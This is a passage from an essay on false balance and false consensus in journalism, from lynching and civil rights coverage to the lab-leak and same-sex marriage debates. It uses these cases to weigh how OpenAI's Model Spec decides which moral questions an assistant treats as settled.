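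Only 8 per cent of stories, and 4 per cent of news reports, focused on the ethics of same-sex marriage or civil unions. The civil rights argument appeared in 49 per cent of stories, and the argument that homosexuality is immoral in 10 per cent. A reader could have learned from these stories that opinion was changing without learning much about whether it should change.

The US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. That week BuzzFeed's editor, Ben Smith, said that on LGBT equality and several other issues "there are not two sides". BuzzFeed was treating the question as settled while tens of millions of Americans still considered it open. Support for same-sex marriage reached about 70 per cent in later Gallup polls, but in 2025 it was 41 per cent among Republicans.

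The later polls don't prove that the journalists of 2013 were right, because a majority can be wrong. The coverage may also have helped change people's minds, in which case the public's agreement would be partly a result of the journalists' decision. Anyone who thinks the journalists were right to treat the question as settled has to defend that view on moral grounds, such as the harm that unequal laws did to gay couples.

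OpenAI's rules don't give an obvious answer here. An assistant could treat equal marriage as a fundamental right, or as a dispute on which countries differ, since most still don't allow it. Mowshowitz quotes a warning from the October 2026 text against a model that decides what society should choose, which would be a reason not to take a side before the public does. A gay couple in 2013 could reply that they already lived in the society that had to make that choice.

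### Questions that journalists closed wrongly

False consensus means treating an open question as settled, or settling a question the wrong way. American newspapers made the second mistake in early 1942, when the government removed people of Japanese descent from the West Coast.

The day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the *Los Angeles Times* said that many of its readers' Japanese neighbours were good Americans. Within two months it was supporting their removal. Walter Lippmann, who had urged reporters to be as careful as scientists, also argued for removal in a column on 12 February 1942. He had spoken to officials on the coast, and he repeated their reasoning that the lack of sabotage so far was a bad sign because the enemy was probably waiting for the best moment to strike. Sabotage would also have confirmed the danger, so no observation could have counted against that theory.

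A week later President Roosevelt signed the order that allowed the removal. The army sent about 120,000 people to camps, roughly two thirds of them American citizens. In a poll that March, 93 per cent of Americans approved of moving Japanese immigrants away from the coast, and 59 per cent approved of moving citizens of Japanese descent. A few small papers dissented, including the *Bainbridge Review* in Washington State. Some officials, including the attorney general, also had doubts, but they voiced them mainly in private, where they couldn't widen the debate in the news. In 1983 a federal commission found no documented case of sabotage or espionage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast. Five years later Congress apologised and paid each survivor $20,000.

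Journalists treated a factual question as settled too early in 2020. That February, Senator Tom Cotton suggested that the COVID-19 outbreak might have begun at a laboratory in Wuhan, though he said there was no evidence that it had. *The Washington Post* reported that Cotton was repeating a "conspiracy theory" that experts had already "debunked". The experts in the story mostly rejected the idea that somebody had built the virus as a weapon, but the *Post* applied the same label to the much less extreme claim that it had leaked by accident.

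The newspaper removed both terms in 2021, explaining that nobody had determined the virus's origin, then or since. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact withdrew an article that had dismissed a claim that the virus was man-made. These corrections didn't show that the laboratory theory was true, and the right answer in February 2020 would have been that nobody knew yet. In 2025 an advisory group of the World Health Organization said that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared.

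Reporters had some excuse for thinking that scientists had settled the matter. In the same month as Cotton's remarks, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning theories that the virus didn't have a natural origin. One of its organisers, Peter Daszak, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan laboratory. In the climate case, oil companies wanted journalists to think that scientists were more divided than they were, whereas the letter made scientists look more certain than the evidence allowed. A reporter who asks what experts think can overestimate or underestimate their agreement if a small group speaks for the rest.

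### What each error costs

False balance and false consensus harm both readers and the people whose treatment is in dispute. If a newspaper makes torture look like a matter of opinion, its readers are less well informed, but prisoners have far more to lose. The officials responsible benefit, because a "controversial" technique is easier to defend than a crime.

When a newspaper wrongly treats a question as settled, the victims lose people who might have defended them, and readers miss objections that could have changed their minds. The newspaper may also lose its readers' trust. Someone who remembers the correction about the Wuhan laboratory has a reason to doubt the next reporter who calls a theory debunked, even when the reporter is right, as with the theory that vaccines cause autism.

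False consensus harmed Japanese Americans, and something close to false balance harmed the CIA's prisoners. In both cases newspapers followed the government, and few officials publicly defended the people it was mistreating. An editor therefore can't protect powerless people by generally preferring one error to the other.

There is still a good argument that false consensus is worse than false balance on moral questions. A falsely balanced article at least includes the right answer, which a careful reader may recognise, while a one-sided article that reaches the wrong conclusion may leave it out. Moral reformers cannot appeal to measurements, so a newspaper that stops printing their arguments removes the main means of correction. John Stuart Mill made a similar case for hearing unpopular opinions in *On Liberty* (1859).

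The argument doesn't justify neutrality on everything, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *p* be the probability that a moral judgement is right. Let *B* be the harm of treating it as open if it is right, and *C* the harm of declaring it settled if it is wrong. Declaring it settled then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and treating it as open has an expected cost of *pB*. Declaring is better whenever

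*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If false consensus does nine times as much harm as false balance, an editor should declare a question settled only when more than 90 per cent sure of the answer. The judgement that slavery is wrong passes that test easily, and would pass even if the ratio were a thousand to one.

Nobody can measure *B* or *C* precisely, but misjudging *p* is the greater danger. Many of the editors who supported the removal of Japanese Americans would have said they were more than 90 per cent sure. Confidence is least reliable when everyone an editor talks to shares the same fears and relies on the same officials for information. The calculation is therefore safest for judgements that have survived long argument between people with different interests.

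*C* also depends on how the losing side is treated. A newspaper that states its judgement and prints the best reply does less damage if it turns out to be wrong than one that treats the reply as shameful. When OpenAI's assistant tells a user that a practice is wrong, the user can generally still ask it for the strongest case in favour. This makes false consensus less harmful from an assistant than from a newspaper with no room for the other side, though only for users who think to ask.

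### OpenAI as the one who sorts

In March 2026 OpenAI defended its chain of command by saying that it didn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it makes a moral judgement when it calls slavery settled and euthanasia open, and a model makes another each time it puts a new question in either group. Rosen's complaint about journalists would then apply to OpenAI too, since it would be setting the limits of debate while saying that it was staying out of the debate.

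OpenAI doesn't claim to have avoided all value judgements. In the same post, it writes that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence alone won't determine which ethical trade-offs they should make. People therefore have to make some of these decisions, and OpenAI wants those decisions written in a document that others can read and dispute.

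OpenAI could also say that deciding whether a question is settled requires less than answering it. A judge who declines to hear a case because it belongs in another court has made a legal decision, but hasn't decided who should win. Similarly, OpenAI can call euthanasia contested without knowing whether it is right. It only has to believe that informed and decent people can disagree about it.

That only partly answers the objection, because "decent" is a moral word. In 1850 many educated Americans defended slavery, and an abolitionist who refused to treat them as one side of a reasonable debate relied on a judgement about slavery itself. People who consider euthanasia murder can object to OpenAI's neutrality on the same ground.

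A stronger reply is that OpenAI has published a short list, which limits what it can do because, it argues, published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". The waterboarding study supports this. No newspaper announced in 2004 that it was changing its policy on the word "torture", and the Harvard students had to go through a century of articles to document the shift. If *The New York Times* had published a rule that waterboarding was torture, its editors would have had to repeal it in public and explain why, while the government was defending the practice. They might still have repealed it, but readers could have objected at once.

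A published rule works this way only if people notice the changes. OpenAI records some of them in a changelog, but Mowshowitz needed a specially made comparison document to find the important differences in the October 2026 edition. The rule also has to be precise enough that people can see when a model departs from it. OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough that one reader can write an answer and another can recognise it as "clearly inside or outside the lines". The exception for fundamental rights is that clear about genocide but not about child marriage, where a model could move from plain condemnation to a neutral survey of opinion without OpenAI changing the wording of the rule.

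Keeping the list short helps less than it seems to, because the model takes no stance by default on questions that aren't on it, and so in effect treats them as contested. A company that followed the same procedure in 1942, listing only the wrongs that almost everyone already recognised, would have treated the removal of Japanese Americans as an open question. That would have been better than supporting the removal, as most newspapers did, but it would have been a poor answer to give a family that had a week to sell its farm.

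OpenAI has also sought guidance from outside the company. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. This is better than indexing, which relies mainly on the views of officials. But a survey measures what people accept, and in March 1942 most respondents would have endorsed the camps. Surveys are more useful for finding where OpenAI's staff have mistaken their own consensus for everybody's.

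In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes a test that would leave less of the decision to the company. He rejects objectivity as too incoherent to be useful. Instead, he calls an answer on a controversial topic neutral if as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage of each side says so. OpenAI could apply this test to its sample answer on taxes by asking supporters and opponents of higher taxes to rate it.

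The test would improve answers to questions that somebody has already classed as controversial, but it doesn't determine which questions those are or who counts as a side. If it were applied to slavery, it would require the approval of people who defend slavery. The obvious response is to exclude them, but whoever does so has decided that the question isn't controversial.

The objection is correct that OpenAI adjudicates morality when it decides which moral questions are settled. It is weaker as a criticism, because every alternative requires similar decisions, even an assistant that is neutral about everything. Publishing these decisions makes them easier to challenge, but OpenAI has published few of the difficult ones. It compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle hard cases, and courts publish their reasoning in such cases, even when the judges disagree. A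 published decision on child marriage, or on whether waterboarding is torture, would give the public more to dispute than another example about genocide.

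## Balance in reporting on lynching, segregation and civil rights

For much of American history, most white people thought that Black people should not have equal rights. Editors covering that dispute could not cite evidence like the temperature record on the moral question, and the wrong side had far more supporters. Reporting on race is therefore a closer precedent for OpenAI's rules than climate reporting. It is also harder to interpret, because in many of the worst cases newspapers left one side out completely or printed unchecked accusations, though critics often cite this reporting as an example of false balance.

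### Lynching in the respectable press

In a lynching, a mob kills someone, usually claiming to punish a crime. At the peak of lynching in the late 19th century, white mobs murdered more than a thousand African Americans in five years. In *Just the Facts* (1998), the media historian David Mindich examined how newspapers covered these killings. In an interview for BackStory's *Reports of Strange Fruit*, he says that most articles in the elite northern papers expressed horror at lynching but "balanced that disgust with a sense that African Americans were committing crimes".

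ThinkProgress's *The dark history of how false balance journalism enabled lynching*, a polemic against modern political reporting, quotes some of the articles Mindich found. *The New York Times* reported that two men "were hanged last night" and that "their crime was the murder of Mr. Benson Blake". It also said a man lynched in Jasper, Alabama, had attempted to assault two white women. It didn't write "allegedly" in either case, although no court had convicted the men.

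These reports balanced the mob's lawlessness against the alleged crime of the person it killed, but white people supplied the account of both, and nobody spoke for the dead man. A reporter who gave the main parties a comparable hearing would at least have asked his family whether he had done it.

Many headlines lacked the restrained tone that Mindich describes. History News Network's *Sociologist says northern newspapers should apologize for how THEY covered lynchings* reproduces examples collected by the sociologist Charles Seguin. *The New York Times* used the headline "A Brutal Negro Lynched" 11 times. In 1893 a newspaper in Saint Paul, Minnesota, began a headline with "Deserved It All". An editor who printed that was taking the mob's side, which is worse than false balance.

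In March 1892 a mob in Memphis took three Black men from jail and shot them. One was Thomas Moss, who ran a grocery that was drawing customers away from a white competitor. *The New York Times* called him Theodore and repeated the mob's claim that the three had died for "ambushing and shooting down" four deputy sheriffs. According to Ida B. Wells, a friend of Moss who edited a Black weekly in the city, white men had gathered outside the store and fired into it, and the people inside had fired back.

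Wells's biographer Paula Giddings tells BackStory that somebody informed Memphis's white newspapers in advance of when and where the lynching would take place, which gave their reporters an unusual chance to find out what happened. They published gruesome details of how the men died but accepted the mob's explanation of why it had killed them. One paper praised the killers for doing everything "decently and in order" while people slept nearby.

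### How Wells checked the accusation

Wells had also believed the usual explanation and assumed that most lynching victims were guilty of something terrible. Frederick Douglass, the best-known Black leader of the century, had believed it for a time too. After Moss's death, Wells began to investigate other lynchings by going to the scenes and interviewing witnesses. She sometimes sent white investigators, who could ask questions that she couldn't. In one case, the Associated Press had reported that a lynched man had raped a seven-year-old girl. Wells found that the girl was 17 and had been in the man's cabin, apparently by choice.

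In *Southern Horrors* (1892), Wells also used figures that the *Chicago Tribune*, a white newspaper, had compiled from press reports. Mobs had killed 728 Black people in eight years and had accused only about a third of them of rape. Defenders of lynching said that it existed to protect white women from rape, but even if every accusation was true, that couldn't explain the other two thirds of the killings.

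Macmillan's *The Cause of Lynching* notes that Wells often quoted white Southern newspapers. Using their reports made it harder for opponents to dismiss her evidence as partisan. The Centre for Free Expression's *What Ida B. Wells Can Teach Journalists About the Value of Objectivity* (2023) points out that although many editors today would forbid a reporter to be an activist, Wells repeatedly stressed that the facts in her reports were impartial. It acknowledges that she may have done this partly to protect her credibility.

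After Wells published an editorial on lynching, a white mob destroyed her newspaper's press, and she moved to New York. Critics also attacked her manner and motives. A *New York Times* correspondent conceded that her "sensational charges" were "unhappily true in the main" but accused her of mixing them with material the correspondent felt sure was false. A *Times* editorial called her "slanderous and nasty-minded".

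A BackStory presenter suggests that advocacy made Wells more accurate but not more objective. That is right if objectivity is a stance, since Wells plainly wanted lynching to stop and the *Times* wrote more dispassionately. But if objectivity is a method, as Lippmann saw it, Wells was much more objective than the *Times*, because another person could have visited the same places and added up the same figures.

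The unchecked accusation also distorted the *Times*'s moral judgement. Its editors already thought lynching was wrong, but one editorial claimed that rape was a crime "to which negroes are particularly prone", and recommended that the South execute convicted rapists and make its courts faster. Some Southern states did pass laws to hurry Black defendants to trial, and one required trials to start within ten days of the sheriff notifying the judge of the crime. If the editors had known that most lynching victims weren't accused of rape, they would have had much less reason to recommend quicker executions.

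An assistant could make a similar mistake by following OpenAI's preference for reliable sources. In 1892 almost any list of reliable sources would have included *The New York Times* and left out a small Black weekly in Memphis. An assistant that relied on such a list would have reported that Moss ambushed the deputies, and might have added that an activist disputed this. To avoid the mistake, it would have needed to compare the evidence for the two accounts instead of the reputations of the papers that printed them.

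### The Southern press and the race beat

Sixty years later, most white newspapers still paid little attention to how Black Southerners lived. In *The Race Beat* (2006), the newspaper editors Gene Roberts and Hank Klibanoff call this neglect "one of the secrets of the success of segregation". *The Civil Rights Struggle and the Press*, a review of the book in Nieman Reports, says that many Southern papers supported and often led the resistance to desegregation, while only a few spoke up against segregation.

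National newspapers made a different mistake. John Popham, a well-mannered, well-connected Virginian, covered the South for *The New York Times* from 1947. In 1955 two white men in Mississippi murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old visitor from Chicago. Popham reported that white Mississippians had responded "with sincere and vehement expressions of outrage". An all-white jury acquitted the killers in about an hour. The killers later sold their account of the murder to a magazine.

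According to The Nation's *And the Beat Goes On…*, Northern journalists got much of their picture of the South from editors such as Harry Ashmore of Arkansas and Hodding Carter Jr. of Mississippi. These editors were charming and relatively liberal, and they predicted steady, peaceful progress, but most of their white neighbours regarded them as traitors. The Northerners quoted their sources accurately, but those sources were not representative of the South. Meanwhile, reporters for the *Baltimore Afro-American* were risking their lives to cover beatings and lynchings, and editors elsewhere could have read their reports.

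Segregationist editors also appealed to fairness. In 1959 a group of them met secretly in an Atlanta hotel and agreed to harass the Associated Press, as Roberts recounts in WNYC Studios' *The Race Beat*. Whenever the agency sent out a routine crime story from the North, they would ask the race of the people involved and why they weren't getting "comparable coverage". Roberts considers this a serious attempt to draw attention away from the South. The editors were partly right, because Northern papers did neglect racism in their own cities, but the papers could have corrected this by reporting more on cities such as Chicago without reporting less on Mississippi.

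Claude Sitton, who replaced Popham, showed what a reporter could do while keeping a neutral tone. In July 1962 he was in a church in Terrell County, Georgia, when a sheriff and his men walked in on a meeting about registering Black voters. He described how the men moved around the room and quoted the sheriff, who said he wanted the county's Black residents to go on living as they had for a hundred years. Sitton did not condemn anyone in the article. The Justice Department sued the sheriff about two weeks after it appeared.

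*The Nation* argues that much of the best civil rights reporting required journalists to abandon the rules of objectivity. Sitton's work is evidence against this, and one of the magazine's examples is weak. It cites Philip Graham, publisher of *The Washington Post*, who arranged for Ashmore to ask a senior official to have President Eisenhower intervene in Little Rock. This was private lobbying by a publisher, so it isn't evidence about how a reporter should write a story.

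In May 1961, the CBS correspondent Howard K. Smith saw Ku Klux Klan members beat Freedom Riders at a Birmingham bus station. The riders were challenging segregation on interstate buses. CBS objected when Smith wanted to end a documentary with a quotation about evil succeeding because good people do nothing, and he lost his job later that year. Smith said the network thought truth lay "somewhere between right and wrong, equidistant between good and evil". If he described it fairly, this was false balance about a moral question. The network could have reported exactly who hit whom and still misled viewers by treating the attackers and their victims as two parties with comparable complaints.

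Public opinion moved as coverage increased. In a 1961 Gallup poll, about 22 per cent of people who had heard of the Freedom Riders approved of what they were doing and 61 per cent disapproved. In March 1965 state troopers attacked peaceful marchers in Selma, Alabama, and ABC interrupted a film about the Nuremberg trials to show the footage. In a national poll that spring, 48 per cent of Americans sided with the civil rights groups in Selma and 21 per cent with the state of Alabama.

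The two polls asked about different events, and a president who supported the marchers also influenced opinion between them. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) provides stronger evidence. Wasow studied Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972 and found that peaceful protests, especially those that met with violence, shaped newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress and public concern about civil rights. The marchers did the most dangerous work, but viewers in Ohio needed somebody to show them what had happened in Selma, and a factual report was enough.

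### What newspapers have apologised for

On 4 July 2004 the *Lexington Herald-Leader* in Kentucky printed a front-page correction in which it admitted neglecting to cover the civil rights movement and wrote, "we regret the omission". Its predecessors had put sit-ins and marches on inside pages or left them out, partly because a publisher thought that attention would encourage the protesters. In 2006 *The Birmingham News* published protest photographs that its staff had taken decades earlier but its editors had never used.

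The *Montgomery Advertiser* apologised in 2018 for its part in justifying and promoting lynching, and Seguin argued that Northern newspapers should apologise too. *The New York Times* published an obituary of Wells that year, 87 years after her death. *The Kansas City Star* went further than most papers in 2020, when it had reporters compare its archives with those of local Black newspapers. They found that the *Star* had mostly portrayed Black residents as criminals and had missed much of what mattered to them.

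It is easy for editors to apologise for decisions they didn't make, and their apologies are weak evidence of what the original editors were thinking. They do show what the later editors think was wrong with the coverage. In these cases, they apologised for siding with mobs or leaving out Black people's lives and opinions, not for quoting too many points of view. The *Star*'s comparison is also a useful way to find omissions, both in newspapers and in ChatGPT's answers. Close reading won't reveal what was left out, so someone has to look at what the excluded people were saying elsewhere.

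### A rule of balance in Jackson, Mississippi

The people excluded by a television station in Jackson asked for balance. Until 1987 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, applied the fairness doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court summarised it in 1969 as requiring stations to discuss public issues and to give each side "fair coverage". Newspapers were exempt, but a broadcaster that ignored the rule could in theory lose its licence.

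WLBT, the main station in Jackson, went on the air in 1953. *Changing Channels* (Mills, 2004) reports that more than 40 per cent of the station's audience was Black, but it employed no Black people and the only church services it broadcast came from a white church. In 1957 Medgar Evers, who led the Mississippi branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP, began asking the station for airtime to answer its programmes, and it repeatedly refused.

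One of those programmes was *The Little Rock Crisis*, in which local officials gave their views on the desegregation of a high school in Arkansas. The FCC's *In re Application of Lamar Life Broadcasting Co* (1968) records WLBT's defence that it considered the programme "non controversial" because the speakers were elected officials, and so didn't have to offer anyone a reply. In Hallin's terms, the station had placed the officials' opinions in the sphere of consensus. A broadcaster can easily escape a duty to be balanced on controversial questions if it also decides which questions are controversial.

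The station manager, Fred Beard, later admitted that he hadn't shown an interview with Thurgood Marshall, the NAACP's leading lawyer. He said that if he had, the rule would have required him to give time to the White Citizens' Council, a segregationist group. Critics of the fairness doctrine often argued that if every opinion creates a duty to broadcast the opposite one, a station can avoid trouble by broadcasting neither.

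Evers finally appeared on WLBT on 20 May 1963, in reply to Jackson's mayor. He said a Black Mississippian knew that a man in the Congo could drive a locomotive, "but in Jackson he cannot drive a garbage truck". He listed the jobs the city barred Black people from, including police officer, fireman and school crossing guard. Most of his speech consisted of facts that any reporter in Jackson could have checked but the station's viewers had rarely heard. A gunman murdered Evers outside his home a few weeks later.

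In 1964 the United Church of Christ and two Black leaders, Aaron Henry and the Reverend R.L.T. Smith, challenged WLBT's licence. The church had secretly trained white residents to monitor a week of the station's programmes. The Federal Communications Commission decided that members of the public had no right to take part in such a case and renewed the licence for a year. A federal appeals court overruled the commission in 1966 and ordered a hearing.

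The hearing didn't help the challengers much, because the commission made them prove most of their charges. Black viewers described complaining to the station, and lawyers attacked them for not remembering the dates. By 1968 nobody could show what the officials had said on *The Little Rock Crisis* 11 years earlier, so the FCC majority found no violation in that broadcast. It held that the challengers had proved only one violation, from September 1962, when WLBT ran paid announcements claiming that Communists were behind the racial unrest and gave nobody a chance to respond. The commission called this an isolated failure and renewed the licence again by five votes to two. The dissenters wrote that a "more flagrant deliberate and serious offender" was unlikely ever to come before them.

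In 1969 the appeals court overruled the commission a second time and told it to find a new licensee. Mills writes that the station really started to change under the non-profit group that ran it in the meantime. The group's integrated board hired William Dilday, the first Black manager of an American television station. He sent reporters to cover stories WLBT had always ignored. In 1980 a majority Black-owned company took over, with Aaron Henry as its chairman.

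Under the fairness doctrine, Evers and his allies could argue that segregation was a public issue and that the law entitled them to a reply, without first persuading Beard or the commission that they were right about it. A rule allowing stations to broadcast only the correct view would have been useless to them, because Beard was sure that his own view was correct. But the doctrine achieved little for 12 years. It became effective when judges let viewers bring complaints themselves, and the programmes improved most after different people began running the station.

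Under the doctrine, the White Citizens' Council would also have had a right to answer Evers. In Jackson in 1963, hearing both sides would have been a great improvement on hearing only the Council's, although anyone who now considers the question of segregation settled would call it false balance.

### What an assistant would have said in 1958

This thought experiment places ChatGPT in 1958, trained on the books and newspapers of the time but following OpenAI's rules for moral questions as worded in 2025. In July 1958, a Virginia sheriff arrested Richard and Mildred Loving in their bedroom for being married, because Richard was white and Mildred was not. Gallup first asked Americans about such marriages that year.

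The table divides a 600-word answer the same way as the earlier death penalty table, but uses only polls of American adults.

| Subject | Year of poll | In favour | Against | Words in favour | Words against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage between white and Black people | 1958 | 4% | 94% | 25 | 575 |
| The Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools | 1954 | 55% | 40% | 345 | 255 |
| The March on Washington, among people who had heard of it | 1963 | about 23% | about 60% | 165 | 435 |

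If space had been divided according to public opinion, the most obvious measure, the case for allowing the Lovings to live together would have had about 25 words, or one sentence. Proportional space left enough room for both sides of the death penalty debate, but here it would have nearly eliminated the correct view. By 2021, 94 per cent of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people, so the same rule would have given that view most of the space only after the argument was over.

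Other measures would have shown more support for marriages like the Lovings'. In 1958 interracial marriage was illegal in 24 of the 48 states, so a count of state laws would have shown an even split. Poll results also depended on the wording of the question. When Gallup asked in 1965 about laws that made such marriages a crime, 72 per cent of Southern white people supported them, compared with 42 per cent of Northern white people. Many people evidently disapproved of these couples but did not want to jail them. Opinion on school segregation was divided by region, and about seven in ten Southern adults disapproved of the Supreme Court's ruling against it.

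OpenAI's rule also refers to evidential support, and an assistant that applied this part of it could have done a lot of good by checking the many factual claims segregationists made. Segregationists said that Black and white schools were separate but equal, but Mississippi spent several times as much on each white pupil as on each Black pupil. They also said that Black children were born less intelligent, but a panel of scientists convened by UNESCO had reported in 1951 that the available knowledge gave no basis for believing this. An assistant could have corrected these errors while remaining neutral on segregation, and the case for segregation would have looked much weaker without them.

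Agreement on the facts would not have ended the dispute over segregation. A segregationist could have conceded every fact and still maintained that white parents had a right to choose their children's company. An assistant that treated this question as it treats euthanasia would have taken no side. In September 1958 the governor of Arkansas closed Little Rock's high schools to prevent integration. If a Black mother there had asked the assistant whether her daughter should be allowed into a white school, it would have told her that people disagreed.

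She might have gotten a better answer under OpenAI's exception for "fundamental human rights violations". The United Nations had adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights ten years earlier, with American support. Article 7 promises equal protection against discrimination, and Article 16, read literally, covers the Lovings, because it says that adults may marry "without any limitation due to race".

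But most American officials treated the Declaration as a statement of ideals that created no legal duties. The Supreme Court declined to rule on Virginia's ban in 1956 and didn't strike it down until 1967. Even people who thought in terms of human rights disagreed about which ones were fundamental. In *Reflections on Little Rock* (1959), the philosopher Hannah Arendt called the right to marry whomever one wishes an elementary human right, and considered integrated schools a minor matter by comparison. Many of her liberal readers were appalled. A company writing the exception in 1958 would very probably have named slavery and genocide, as OpenAI does, and left segregation among the questions on which its assistant took no stance.

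Taking a side could have been worse than staying neutral. OpenAI also wants a plain answer when there is no valid opposing view, and a company that looked at the poll on interracial marriage might have concluded that there was none. Its assistant would then have told couples like the Lovings, as its own view, that they shouldn't marry. Neutrality would have protected against that error. It would also have given people in Jackson an argument for integration that they weren't getting from WLBT.

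So the neutral default would have been better than the prevailing opinion of 1958 but worse than the right answer. The company could have improved on it by tying its rights exception to the text of the Declaration, which would have given the assistant a reason to contradict the 94 per cent of the public who disapproved of interracial marriage. OpenAI could do something similar now for at least some questions. For example, Article 16 also requires that spouses be "of full age" and consent freely, which would give the assistant a basis for saying that child marriage is wrong, even in countries that permit it. OpenAI would still have to choose which articles count as fundamental.

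## The argument that a neutral voice hides a standpoint

The mother in Little Rock could have complained instead that the assistant's answer wasn't really neutral, because somebody had decided which arguments to include, which to put first, and whether her question was about her daughter's rights or her neighbours' preferences. Press critics have long said the same about newspapers. Since 2010 many of them have called the papers' neutral voice "the view from nowhere", borrowing the phrase from a philosopher who valued objectivity.

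### Nagel's phrase and Rosen's criticism

Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) is about how people can combine their own view of the world with a more objective one that includes them and their viewpoint. Nagel regards objectivity as a method of understanding and as a matter of degree. A man who thinks a room is cold may realize that it feels cold because he has just got out of a hot bath. His new understanding is more objective because it covers both the room and the reason it felt cold to him. A physicist can be more objective still by describing the temperature in terms that a creature unable to feel heat or cold could understand.

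Nagel thought objectivity could not give a complete account of the world, because an objective account would leave out, for example, what it is like to feel cold. But he thought it was still a way of finding out how things are, and he applied it to ethics too. He argued that someone with a migraine, who wants it to stop, can step back and see that such pain is bad whoever has it. Objectivity in this sense can lead away from neutrality. A person who looked at slavery this way would give an enslaved person's suffering the same weight as anyone else's, and would have a strong reason to condemn the practice.

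Rosen used the phrase "the view from nowhere" to criticise the press, most fully in a November 2010 post on his blog, PressThink. He described it as a way for journalists to seek trust by advertising that they have no view. He argued that they often place themselves between two extremes and call that position impartial, which also protects them from the accusations of bias they expect. Rosen did not object to checking facts, and he praised Nagel's habit of stepping back. But he criticised journalists for writing as if they had no viewpoint, whereas Nagel's thinker steps back and learns that his own viewpoint is one of many.

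Rosen thought this pretence encouraged bad habits. Reporters who had reached a conclusion would find a think-tank expert to state it for them. Editors would take complaints from both sides as a sign that they had got a story right, although both sides may also complain about a story that is wrong.

### The argument premise by premise

Rosen didn't set out the argument formally, but it goes roughly as follows:

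Premise 1: Every report includes some facts, leaves out others, and presents them in a particular order and vocabulary.

Premise 2: Those choices reflect the values of the people who make them.

Premise 3: Reporters who write as if they had no standpoint hide those values, and so claim an authority they haven't earned.

Premise 4: Reporters shouldn't claim authority they haven't earned.

Conclusion: Reporters should disclose their standpoint or openly take a stand.

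Premise 1 is true, and OpenAI's 2025 text gives a good example. A user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. One of the rejected replies describes the square as the place where China's leaders proclaimed the People's Republic in 1949, and mentions its monument and Mao's mausoleum. This is all accurate, but it leaves out the massacre of 1989, and OpenAI condemns the reply as censorship. More generally, Stray notes that there are plenty of ways to deceive people using only true facts.

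Premise 2 is also true, but it is weaker than it sounds. Riverton's reporter has to decide whether to open with the pool's $390,000 loss or with the number of children who learned to swim there, and no audit can show which matters more. But reporters make many other choices because of a deadline, or because only one councillor answered the phone. They also rely on values that everyone in the dispute shares. Mayor Marsh and Councillor Reyes would both expect the story to mention the loss but not the colour of the changing rooms. The argument works only if the reporter's values favour one side, and critics have to show that case by case, as the Harvard students did when they found that newspapers used the word "torture" much more readily for foreign interrogators than for American ones.

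Whether premise 3 is true depends on where a report gets its authority. If the Riverton paper prints the loss and tells readers where to find the accounts, they can check the figure without believing anything about the reporter, so the paper has earned its authority on that point. But the accounts can't show that the loss deserved the first paragraph. Objectivity as a method helps reporters check claims much more than it helps them choose which claims to check. Premise 3 is therefore more often true of the choices behind a report than of the facts in it.

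Premise 4 is hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Reporters could stop claiming to have no standpoint and still not describe or argue for their own. Editors could also reduce the influence of any one standpoint by hiring people with different ones, or by asking a story's likely critics what it leaves out.

The conclusion also combines two remedies that can conflict: disclosing a standpoint and taking a stand. Suppose the Riverton reporter's children swim at the pool every week. The reporter could mention this in a line at the end of an otherwise detached story, disclosing the connection without taking a stand. Or the reporter could write that the council was wrong to close the pool and never mention the children. Readers would then know the reporter's opinion but not an important reason for it.

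In a debate described in notes on Joho the Blog, the moderator summarised Rosen's view that journalists should disclose their standpoint so that readers can judge the work accordingly. The other speaker, an editor, thought journalists should show their commitment to balance by keeping their opinions to themselves, but also wanted them to take "a first cut at which arguments are the most rigorous". A reporter who judged arguments about the death penalty this way would help one side, even without expressing an opinion on executions.

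Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. On average they suggested about $20 when they kept this secret and about $24 when they disclosed it, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up the difference. An adviser with a cash incentive to mislead is a poor model of a reporter with political leanings, but a columnist who has announced a bias may still feel freer to indulge it.

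### Lowery and "moral clarity"

In June 2020, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, the reporter Wesley Lowery published *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists* in *The New York Times*. Coverage of the protests over Floyd's death had widened existing divisions over race within journalism, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Objectivity isn't a magic wand* (2020). Lowery accused the mainstream press of letting white reporters and editors decide almost alone what counted as objective truth. He also wrote that the press had calibrated this truth "to avoid offending the sensibilities of white readers", a passage quoted in Press Watch's *Elite media defines neutrality in terms of a white guy* (2020).

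Lowery's charge is a specific version of premise 2. Somebody has to decide whether a story about a police shooting opens with the police account or the family's. If nearly all editors have had similar experiences with the police, they may not notice they have made a choice. Editors also tend to look for bias in what reporters say publicly. That summer the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* stopped Alexis Johnson, a Black reporter, from covering the protests after she joked on Twitter that litter left by concertgoers was the work of looters. Reporters who had strong opinions about the police but hadn't posted them could still cover the protests.

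Lowery called for "moral clarity". He wanted reporters to write that the police shot someone, instead of "officer-involved shooting". The direct wording is more accurate, and choosing it doesn't require a moral theory. He also wanted reporters to say clearly when politicians use racist stereotypes, which takes a moral judgement of the kind the BBC struggled with over Trump's tweet. Lowery argued that racism consists of what people say and do, whatever is in their hearts. On that view a reporter can document racism, but still needs to defend a definition of it.

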